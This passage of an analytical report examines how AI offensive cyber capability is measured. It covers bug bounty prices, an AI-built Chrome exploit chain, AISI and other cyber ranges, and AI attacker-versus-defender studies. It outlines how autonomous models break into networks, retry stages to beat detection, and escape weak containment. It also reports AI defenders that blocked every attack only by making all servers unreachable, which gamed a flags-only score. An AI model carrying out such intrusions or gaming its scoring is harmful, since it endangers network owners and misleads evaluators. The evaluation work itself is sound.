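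Published maximums are also a poor guide to what researchers normally receive. By October 2025 Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, although several individual reports had earned $500,000. Some rewards have never been claimed. When Apple offered $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts, nobody had ever demonstrated such an attack to the company. A reward may go unclaimed because it is too low or because the attack is too hard for everyone who has tried it.

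Contest prizes have similar limits. Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which researchers attack current products in front of judges. The organisers set the prize amounts in advance, and contestants compete for publicity as well as prizes.

Brokers, who buy exploits and usually resell them to governments, come closer to a real market. Google acknowledges in its FAQ that they may pay more than it does, but says the money comes "with strings attached". The seller has to keep quiet and accept that the buyer may use the exploit against people such as activists and dissidents. A broker's price therefore includes payment for exclusivity and silence, and perhaps for the seller's legal risk. A broker's published price list shows the most the broker offers, not what sellers received, and tends to leave out the conditions that decide the final amount, such as how long the exploit must keep working. These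 lists don't show how much of the price gap between a part and a complete chain is due to the work involved.

### How AI changed the payments in 2026

In spring 2026 Google cut its payments for single Chrome flaws while keeping the award for a complete chain at up to $250,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a new base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw, with more paid if an attacker can easily reach or exploit it. Researchers complained that some rewards had shrunk to a tenth of their former size. After AI tools produced a surge of submissions, Google also began phasing out bonuses for working exploits that read and write memory or run code, which are the skills in the upper tiers of ExploitBench.

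Google's Android programme moved in the same direction, lowering payouts for basic flaws while raising the top award for the Titan M from $1 million to $1.5 million (Android Authority, 2026). Google wanted to direct researchers towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

So in Google's programmes, payments for parts fell relative to payments for chains. This is consistent with AI having made parts plentiful while chains stayed scarce. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes a statement that Google expected its total payments for 2026 to increase even though individual reports might earn less. A company would expect that if it planned to buy many more parts at a lower price each.

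But Google also gave a reason unrelated to how hard flaws are to find. In a statement quoted by HotHardware, it said AI had made it much easier to explain a flaw's cause, suggest a fix and look for similar flaws. Researchers used to do that work as part of a good report, and Google now does much of it with its own tools. Some of the cut reflects the lower value of written explanations, which attackers don't need.

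Many of the new reports were also worthless. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its programme for open-source software. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some earlier reports described attacks that could not happen, and others described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. The Internet Bug Bounty, another programme, had already paused new submissions in the spring. Staff have to read every report, so more bad reports make a programme more expensive to run even if the supply of real flaws stays the same.

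Less than two weeks later, Google changed its Chrome payments again, quadrupling the base rates for memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). A $500 base rate would become $2,000. If the award for a chain stayed at $250,000, a complete chain paid about 44 times as much as a basic flaw report under the 2024 rules, 500 times in the spring and 125 times in October. These categories do not match exactly, because the 2026 base rate is only a starting point. Even so, the work needed to turn a flaw into a chain can hardly have increased elevenfold and then fallen by three quarters within six months.

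Apple's revision is weak evidence about AI either way, since Apple made it before the surge of 2026 and gave the threat from spyware as its reason. It is unclear whether parts have become cheaper relative to complete chains in private sales, because there is no public record of completed sales of comparable exploits over several years.

### What one Chrome chain cost to build

A case where someone reported the time and money spent is a better guide to the work involved. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, won Google's first $250,000 award for a complete Chrome chain under the 2026 rules. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, writes that the company built the chain between 2 and 7 August. He estimates that such a chain would have taken a team of four about six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first submission took two months.

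The chain used three previously unknown flaws and ran code outside Chrome's sandbox on Windows when the victim loaded a web page. XBOW's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) points out. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said the work took one researcher, six days and about $40,000 of computing, in a press release carried by 蕃新聞 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026).

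By these figures, the human labour fell roughly 99%, from at least 24 person-months to about a week. The comparison leaves out the years of expertise behind XBOW's platform, and it comes from a company with a product to sell. But the reduction would still be very large if the work had really taken several weeks. Meanwhile, Google's maximum award for a chain hardly changed, so anyone using it to estimate how hard a chain is to build would have missed the drop.

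Google also makes at most four awards of this size a year, according to *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026). That caps its spending on them at $1 million a year, so it has little need to lower the award as complete chains get easier to build. The number of awards may be a better sign of difficulty than their size. By mid-October Google had made one award under rules that were about six months old, which suggests that complete chains were still rare among researchers who report to Google. This count doesn't measure how common they were among attackers, who don't report their chains.

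Few people would have expected this result from GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on recent V8 flaws. However, XBOW's staff divided the attack into parallel efforts with narrower goals, and so did some of the planning that a model working alone would have had to do. A model with a fairly low component score can therefore produce a complete chain when an expert directs it, though one success does not show how often this works.

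### How much weight a component result deserves

If prices did measure work, a model that produced the renderer exploit for free under the 2024 Chrome terms would have saved an attacker $55,000 of the chain's $305,000 cost, or 18%. Under Apple's terms, it would save about 3% of the cost of a sandbox escape and 1% of the cost of reaching the kernel. An evaluator who relied on those figures would give very little weight to success against one component.

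This calculation leaves out that the value of a part depends on what the attacker already has. Imagine a spy agency that has a working escape from Safari's sandbox but has just lost its exploit for the page's process because Apple patched the flaw. Apple would pay at most $10,000 for a replacement, but the replacement would restore the agency's ability to carry out an attack for which Apple pays up to $300,000. An amateur with no sandbox escape could do little with the same exploit. A model's success against one component is therefore more worrying if well-equipped attackers can use the model, which bounty prices don't reflect.

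Price lists are even less useful for attacks on whole companies. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron AI chained two flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, through which it could reach OpenAI's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes one as a memory flaw in widely used image software and the other as a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on setup. Product bounties set prices for the first kind of flaw, but the second exists at only one company and so has no standard price. The price of the image flaw alone would have been a poor guide to what the two could do together.

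Prices are still useful for deciding which missing protections matter most. Apple and Google have both offered several times as much for escaping the browser's outer sandbox as for running code inside it, though the size of the gap differs between them. A browser test with that sandbox switched off leaves out the higher-priced step, so an evaluator should not count success on it as a nearly complete attack. To decide how much it should count, the evaluator needs to know how much more time, computing and expert help the rest of the chain would take. XBOW's figures of six days and $40,000 are a start, but they cover a single successful attempt, and a useful estimate would also have to include failed ones.

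## What do attacks on whole simulated networks show?

An exploit chain like XBOW's gives an attacker a foothold on one computer. In an attack on a company, much of the work comes after that. The attacker has to find out what else is on the network, collect passwords, and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all this in one continuous attack.

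### How a range test runs

The testers build a network of virtual machines and give the model one to work from, typically running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The model may also start with a working password or a foothold inside the network. The testers give it an objective, such as gaining administrator rights over the network's Windows machines. The model then runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, without human help.

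A run ends when the model reaches the objective, gives up or uses up its budget. Testers set the budget in hours, commands or *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A reported failure means that the model did not reach the objective within that budget.

These tests also need proof of success that does not depend on the model's own report. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checks for a marker file on each machine, and for tasks that require full control, the file must be in a folder reserved for the administrator. Testers for the *Cyber Weapon Index*, a ranking kept by the US consulting company Booz Allen, check what the model did against network traffic, security logs and records from the servers that manage the network's accounts.

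### The Last Ones

AISI has tested about a dozen models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The planned route has 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), these steps include scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

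Models get up to 100 million tokens per run. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

No model had finished the range before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives its average as 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Both versions of the Anthropic model have the same name, so readers need to know which one a "Mythos Preview" score refers to.

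A model can score much higher on single tasks than on a whole network, as GPT-5.5 did. AISI has six single tasks that it thinks would each take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. On The Last Ones, with a limit up to 40 times as large, it failed seven times out of ten.

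A model can also fail a range for reasons unrelated to the range's main subject. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

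Neither range had defenders or defensive software when AISI ran these tests, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to address two of these weaknesses. It gave the network stronger defences and planted no route for the model to find. AISI spent five months on the range and built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The NCSC helped review the design.

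The simulated company's corporate, management and research parts each have their own Active Directory, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. The network also has single sign-on, endpoint protection and other security measures that a careful company would use.

The models began each run on a Kali Linux machine, connected to the network but without passwords for the company's systems. Their objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. To prove it, they had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form of the password that Windows stores) for that part's built-in administrator account. Zorz writes that AISI gave them this objective and nothing else.

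| Model | Completed runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, below the token limit for The Last Ones.

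According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Some news coverage contrasted the five months spent building the range with the five hours of the fastest run. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI did not time human experts attacking the same network, so the result does not show how much faster the models are than people.

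AISI reports that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A model can succeed on a range with a planted weakness by recognising something it has seen before, but on Zero Energy it first had to find out whether there was any way in.

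Component tests can also understate the difference between two models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had scored almost the same on Irregular's single network-attack tasks. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol never succeeded. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### What was missing from Zero Energy

AISI published a long list of ways the test differed from an attack on a real company. Some of these differences made the models' task easier, and others probably made it harder.

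| Condition of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Router misconfiguration gave the models direct access to internal systems | Easier |
| No security operations centre, and no human or AI incident response | Easier |
| Windows virtualisation-based security, including Credential Guard, switched off | Easier |
| No patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| Small network | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
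| No cloud services or cloud identity provider | Unclear, though most companies now rely on them |
| No real users and no leftover old systems | Harder, because there were fewer mistakes to exploit |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human guidance, and limits on budget and supporting software | Harder |
| One narrow objective | The models did not have to stay hidden, keep their access or do damage |
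| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Public users would meet more refusals |

The router misconfiguration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They still had no passwords, but they could reach protected services and the servers that manage the company's accounts without taking over the internet-facing machines that AISI had meant them to get through first. AISI therefore treats the results as those of an attacker who already has a foothold, so Zero Energy demonstrated an end-to-end compromise from inside a network but not from the internet. The next version of the range will test the two starting positions separately. The range was still not trivial, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed.

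Disabling Credential Guard may also have made a substantial difference, because it protects the stored credentials that attackers often use to advance through Windows networks. Credential Guard worked badly in the range because AISI ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. A rerun on physical computers might show whether the models could still succeed with it on.

The missing patches matter only if one of the successful attacks used a flaw that a later update fixed. In that case, a company that installed updates promptly would have been safe from that attack, although the models might have found another. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. It also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

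### Steps completed and attacks completed

AISI's two scores for The Last Ones give different impressions of the same runs. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps and Opus 4.6 completed 50%, which looks like a moderate improvement. But Mythos Preview finished 30% of its attacks, while Opus 4.6 finished none.

The average of 22 steps also hides how uneven Mythos Preview's runs were. Its ten attempts totaled about 220 steps, and the three complete ones account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average, but a company under attack would care far more about the three complete runs.

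Milestone scores are most useful before any model can finish. Until April 2026, every model scored zero end to end on The Last Ones, and only the step counts could show that models were getting closer. But step counts may not show what held a model back. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

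Points for milestones are also hard to award fairly when the route is unknown. If AISI had given points on Zero Energy for taking over the outward-facing machines, the Astra models would have lost points for bypassing them, even though they reached the objective. An end-to-end score avoids that problem, but a zero could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol got nowhere or that it stopped just short of the end. Neither kind of score distinguishes between two models that succeed every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-6 Astra is visible only in time and cost.

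### From stage scores to a complete attack

An evaluator with only component scores might estimate the chance of a complete attack by multiplying them. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the stages are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That chance would fall to about 35% with ten stages and about 3% with the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

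On this view, a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of the time would have to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising that figure to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. The first version of Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs and the newer version finished six, so the newer one may have been only slightly better at each step. With only ten runs each, some of the difference may also be luck.

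The calculation no longer holds if the model can try again. If the model in the five-stage example gets one retry at each stage, with an independent chance each time, its success rate per stage rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises from 59% to 95%. A second route also helps. If two independent routes each work 59% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 83%. On Zero Energy, the Astra models typically worked for 15 or 43 hours with no defender to interrupt them, so they had plenty of time to retry stages and try other routes.

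But a retry helps only if the first failure was bad luck. If a 90% success rate means that the model always fails against one kind of server in ten, it will fail again on the retry.

The stages may also depend on one another, so the same five component scores can be consistent with very different completion rates. Without retries, a model that passes each stage 90% of the time completes 90% of its runs if its failures at all five stages fall in the same runs, but only 50% if it never fails two stages in the same run.

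A model can do even worse on a complete attack if it has trouble connecting the stages. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail at putting them in order or recovering from their own errors. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios despite its perfect score on the single network-attack tasks. Multiplying its success rates on those tasks would predict 100% for any number of stages, so its failures must have come from something the tasks leave out.

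### AgentCyberRange

Liu, Dai and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, built AgentCyberRange, a set of ranges for other researchers to download and run. It tests two parts of an intrusion separately. In the first, the model attacks 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws, of which 18 are zero-days, 56 were already public and 36 were added by the researchers. In the second, the model starts at the entry point of a simulated company network and tries to take over as much as it can. The eight networks have 156 machines in total, of which 43 are on a path the attacker needs and the rest are decoys. Some networks also have antivirus software, fake services that reveal an intruder, or an AI defender.

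Each model had two hours per task, with at most 150 actions against a web application and 500 inside a network. The scores are the share of targets that the model exploited or took over, so they are closer to milestone scores than end-to-end scores. In the table, "average" is the mean of three attempts, and "at least once" counts a target if any of the three succeeded.

| Model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, at least once | Network targets, average | Network targets, at least once |
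|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Retries helped GPT-5.5, but much less than they would have if every target were equally hard and every failure were bad luck. In that case, its average success rates imply that three attempts would succeed at least once on 41% of the web flaws and 68% of the network targets. The actual figures were 28% and 44%, because the model failed every attempt on some targets.

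The averages also combine very different results. The best models took over nearly all of some networks but got no further than the entry point in others. Liu and colleagues found that models wasted effort on machines with no weakness and failed to use what they had already gained. In one case, models took control of a company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for passwords, so they missed the way to the next machine. On the web applications, the main difficulty was finding the flaws. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away.

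More specific hints raised GPT-5.5's score from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% in the networks. The gain on the web applications was larger than the gap between the best and worst models. Any report of such a score therefore has to state what the model was told at the start, because a real attacker may know much more or much less about a company than the model was told.

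These percentages are not directly comparable with AISI's, mainly because of the time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have turned all 12 of its successes into failures.

### An index that averages two abilities

Booz Allen's index is the average of two scores, one from a component test and one from a network test. The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets through an intrusion, from first access to full administrative control of the network. Booz Allen runs the intrusion both with and without starting credentials.

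The October 2026 edition covers 30 models. Claude Opus 5 came first. It set a new high for finding flaws and gained full control of the network in every attempt in both scenarios. Yet the highest attack score for any American model was 86, so the score evidently depends on something besides reaching the objective.

The average doesn't show which of the two abilities a model has. A model that scored 90 for finding flaws and 30 for carrying out attacks would average 60, as would a model that scored 60 on both. The first would be more useful to a spy agency that has its own hackers and wants new zero-days, and the second to a criminal who wants a model to do the whole job. China's GLM-5.3-Flash came seventh overall but scored 70 for attacks, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in the previous edition. Booz Allen still found a clear American lead in finding flaws. The overall ranking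 therefore understates how well GLM-5.3-Flash did at carrying out attacks, the part of the test that most resembles a real intrusion. The model also runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor or block an attack.

Refusals also make the average harder to interpret. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen lacked specially authorised accounts, but models that refuse may still help to find flaws. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk. Their low attack scores reflect their safeguards as well as their ability, and could rise sharply if somebody got past the safeguards. Liu and colleagues instead excluded 12 runs from Claude Opus 4.7's results because the model had refused, while AISI had the safeguards switched off.

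The ranking may also depend on the software around the model. Booz Allen gives each model an attacking machine but no list of tools to choose from and no additional software to organise its work. Liu and colleagues ran four of their six models in coding tools made by the models' own developers, so AgentCyberRange compares combinations of a model and a tool. That software can determine whether a model succeeds, as it did for GPT-5.5 on one bug in ExploitBench. Booz Allen's ranking could therefore change if each model had the best software available for it, as it would when used by a serious attacker.

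## How much do active defenders change the result?

When models beat AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, nobody was trying to stop them. Other researchers have tested attackers with defences running, and the effects range from none to complete prevention. The results vary partly because the researchers meant different things by "defended".

### Blocking, recording and responding

Automated endpoint protection acts without human approval. Zero Energy had it, and some AgentCyberRange networks had antivirus software. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested a commercial product that can also automatically investigate an incident and cut off a suspicious user account.

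Some monitoring only records what happens. If nobody acts on the alarms, an attacker can set off many of them and still reach the objective. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a live university network where staff watched the logs but let the attacks continue.

An active defender responds to alarms during the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave this role to an AI model, as did two related studies by overlapping teams. Some AgentCyberRange networks also had an AI defender.

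### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work, developed alias2-mini.

The researchers first tested the attacker without active defenders. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) on eight networks from the research platform MHBench, with an hour for each network. It captured 14 of 27 in a commercial training lab, and the older Opus 4.5 captured all five in a smaller one. Opus 4.6 also took over two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as 41–100% success, a range that combines percentages of flags captured with percentages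 of machines taken over.

They then added defenders to two of the MHBench networks, one with six machines and one with 30. On the six-machine network, the attacker's score fell from six flags to four when a defender protected one machine. On the 30-machine network, protecting one machine made almost no difference, with the attacker capturing 18 to 21 flags, compared with 20 before. When defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. One such defence of the larger network cost $1.31.

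But on the larger network the defenders achieved this by setting the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. That kept out the attacker but would also have kept out the company's staff and customers. The test counted only captured flags, so it didn't penalize the defenders for shutting the network down.

An earlier study shows how much this omission can matter. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical one. The defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. That fell to 23.9% if the machine's services also had to stay available, and to 15.2% if the defence also had to be one that no intruder could have got past. The attackers gained access in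 28.3% of cases. The defenders' success rate was about twice the attackers' on the loosest definition and about half on the strictest, though only the first difference was statistically significant. The attackers failed to get into about 72% of the machines, so most machines that escaped intrusion did not meet the strictest definition of defence.

On the two CYBER RANGES networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrator passwords for every machine. The attacker began with only the addresses of the outward-facing systems.

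| Network and defender | First detection | Attacker contained | Machines lost | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, none | – | – | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company, Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company, alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Never | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military, none | – | – | 16, including some beyond the original 15 | About 48 hours over several sessions |
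| Military, Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 48 minutes | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military, alias2-mini | Never | Never | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 as defender slowed and limited the attack but did not prevent it. It changed the company's passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring software, and the attacker used that software to recover the new passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the defender tripled the time to compromise, but they also report that the attacker had extracted the company's stored account credentials after about four and a half hours. The company may therefore have lost control of its accounts only slightly later than it would have without a defender.

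The drop from 11 machines to 6 is also less certain than it looks. In another undefended run, the attacker took only 6 machines because some workstations crashed. The upper figure in the paper's headline claim, that defenders cut attacker success to 0–55%, appears to come from this comparison, since 6 is 55% of 11. The claim leaves out the weaker defences, including alias2-mini, which saved no machines on the same network.

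On the military network, Opus 4.6 contained the attack completely. It noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker made no significant progress in the remaining six hours. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over this network. It had 3 machines after a first session of about four hours and 8 in a later session of about eleven hours. So in a run of just under seven hours, the defender probably saved only a handful of the 15 machines.

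Another reason for caution is that Opus 4.6's perfect result may be partly due to protections that were already in place. When alias2-mini defended the same network, it monitored the wrong part, put its firewall rules on its own computer and never noticed the attack, yet the attacker took nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections.

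The attacker was also unusually easy to notice. It produced thousands of alerts even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy, and they think their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. Newer models may be no stealthier, since GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on Irregular's test of avoiding detection.

### Does the network matter more than the defender?

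The researchers ran each pairing in the table only once, but a follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), added 20 runs on the same two networks. Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-backed hacking groups against the same two defender models, with about five and a half hours for each run. The researchers counted all ten runs on the company network as compromises and none of the ten on the military network.

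They conclude that the network's layout decided the outcome. The company network let an attacker move fairly freely after getting in, whereas firewalls and separate zones divided the military one. A better defender still limited the damage. Defending the company network, Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 machines and alias2-mini lost 9.8.

The networks differed in more than layout, however. The company network had factory-set passwords on important systems, and the researchers found that changing them before the attack was the most effective thing a defender did. Also, the same attacking model had needed about 48 hours to take over the military network without a defender, so five and a half hours may have been too short. The researchers reply that the attackers had run out of promising approaches and were repeating themselves well before the end.

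The split between the networks was also less clear than "ten out of ten" suggests, because the researchers scored two runs differently even though the attacker took two machines in each. In one company run, the defender limited the attacker to two firewalls, and the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one military run, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted this as a "marginal defense".

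### A commercial product that responds by itself

The defenders in these studies used open-source security tools, mainly Wazuh and Velociraptor. Prinos and Brush argue that such tools are a poor stand-in for the products many companies buy. Open-source tools follow rules set by the people who run them, whereas leading commercial products also have automatic systems that can intervene without such rules. Prinos and Brush cite figures that put the six leading vendors' combined market share at 57.7%.

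Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, an automated tool that attacks a customer's network to find its weaknesses. Over nine days, they ran NodeZero 20 times against an eight-machine laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. Between attacks, an AI model chose which optional protection rules to switch on. Prinos and Brush compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a small security model from Cisco in this role. The models did nothing during an attack, but Microsoft's automatic response system could act at any time.

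In the runs after the models began choosing rules, the product logged 4,758 blocked actions. The models' rules blocked 51 of them, and Microsoft's automatic system blocked the other 99%. The number it blocked varied widely between runs. With the same settings, it blocked 111 actions in one test and 991 in another two days later.

Some of that variation may come from the testing itself. Alerts left over from earlier attacks made the product treat the machines as high-risk and intervene more. In early trials this stopped later attacks almost completely, so Prinos and Brush started clearing old alerts between runs, but by then they had finished half of the comparisons. Such alerts would also build up on a customer's network, so an attacker who tried repeatedly might face an increasingly strict defence.

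The study is good evidence that an open-source tool cannot reproduce what a commercial product does, because the automatic system did nearly all of the recorded blocking. But it doesn't show that the commercial product is harder to beat. Prinos and Brush did not run the same attacks against an open-source alternative, and they report the number of blocks and alerts, not how often the attacker took over the network. Many blocks may not mean many failed attacks, because one cut-off account can produce hundreds of blocks as the attacker keeps trying to use it. Prinos and Brush also cite an earlier test of eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks.

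Their argument applies less strongly to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* than to tests that install open-source software and leave it alone, because the AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* could respond automatically even though the tools could not. Neither study tested an AI attacker against a commercial product, which many real intruders would face. Prinos and Brush do not show how an attacker built on a language model would fare.

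### A live network whose staff held back

Lin and colleagues used a more realistic target, the computer science department network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals to look for flaws in it and gave AI agents the same task. The agents included two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model directs a team of helper agents. Both people and agents started with a student-level account, and the comparison covered up to ten hours of work.

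The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were genuine. The other version cost about $18 an hour to run, while the researchers put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour. The models were from 2025 and much weaker than today's, so the ranking probably understates what current agents could do on the same network.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped, so the test could not show whether ARTEMIS or the professionals would have finished their work against staff who were trying to remove them. The staff had good reason to be careful with a network that people were using, and a researcher also watched each agent and could shut it down.

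Participants earned points for the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found and lost none for being noticed. ARTEMIS had up to eight helpers working at once, so it could follow several leads that a person would have had to take in turn. That much simultaneous activity might have been a disadvantage against staff who could disconnect ARTEMIS. Counting the actions that staff had to approve for each participant would give a rough idea of who would have been caught.

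The study is still useful for comparing component tests with whole networks. Using GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the capture-the-flag puzzles in Cybench, and a simpler agent with the same model solved 45.9%. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and the simpler agent scored 19.4. An evaluator who had only the Cybench scores would have thought the two agents about equally capable.

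### Scoring an attack that someone can interrupt

A slow attack on an undefended system costs more to run than a fast one but succeeds as completely, whereas an active defender may stop it before it finishes. Evaluators therefore need to record when the defender first noticed the attacker (*time to detection*), when the attacker could no longer advance (*time to containment*), and how many machines, accounts or files the attacker had taken by then.

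Detection time by itself is a poor guide to the outcome. The fastest detection on the company network in *Synthetic APTs* took about 8 minutes, but the defender, alias2-mini, still lost all 12 machines. On the military network, one attack failed even though alias2-mini never detected it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, alias2-mini detected the attacker on the company network much sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it changed no passwords and, four hours in, locked itself out of its own computer.

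Detection by a commercial product is also hard to time. Prinos and Brush found that Microsoft's logs combine some repeated alerts into one entry an hour, and that blocks under the optional rules typically appeared 8 to 24 minutes away from the nearest matching attack. One rule, meant to catch the theft of stored passwords, produced 55 alerts, mostly about ordinary Windows activity. An evaluator who took the first alert as the moment of detection could credit the product with detecting an attack it had missed.

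Containment times give some idea of how an active defender, which Zero Energy lacked, might have changed the result. The defender that contained the attack on the military network took 48 minutes. A response that quick would have interrupted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about 15% of the way through. But the same defender failed to contain the attacker on the company network in 12 hours, and Astra is a far stronger attacker than Opus 4.6. It is therefore unclear whether a response team would have stopped Astra, even though it would have had plenty of time to try.

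A score should also include the harm the defence causes. In Defence Cyber Marvel, a military exercise involving the UK and partner countries, teams defend networks against human attackers. According to Elastic, whose security software the defenders use, the organisers score them on keeping systems available, detecting attacks, reporting incidents and restoring what was damaged. Under such rules, the AI defenders that made all 30 machines unreachable would have scored badly for availability, even though they stopped every attack.

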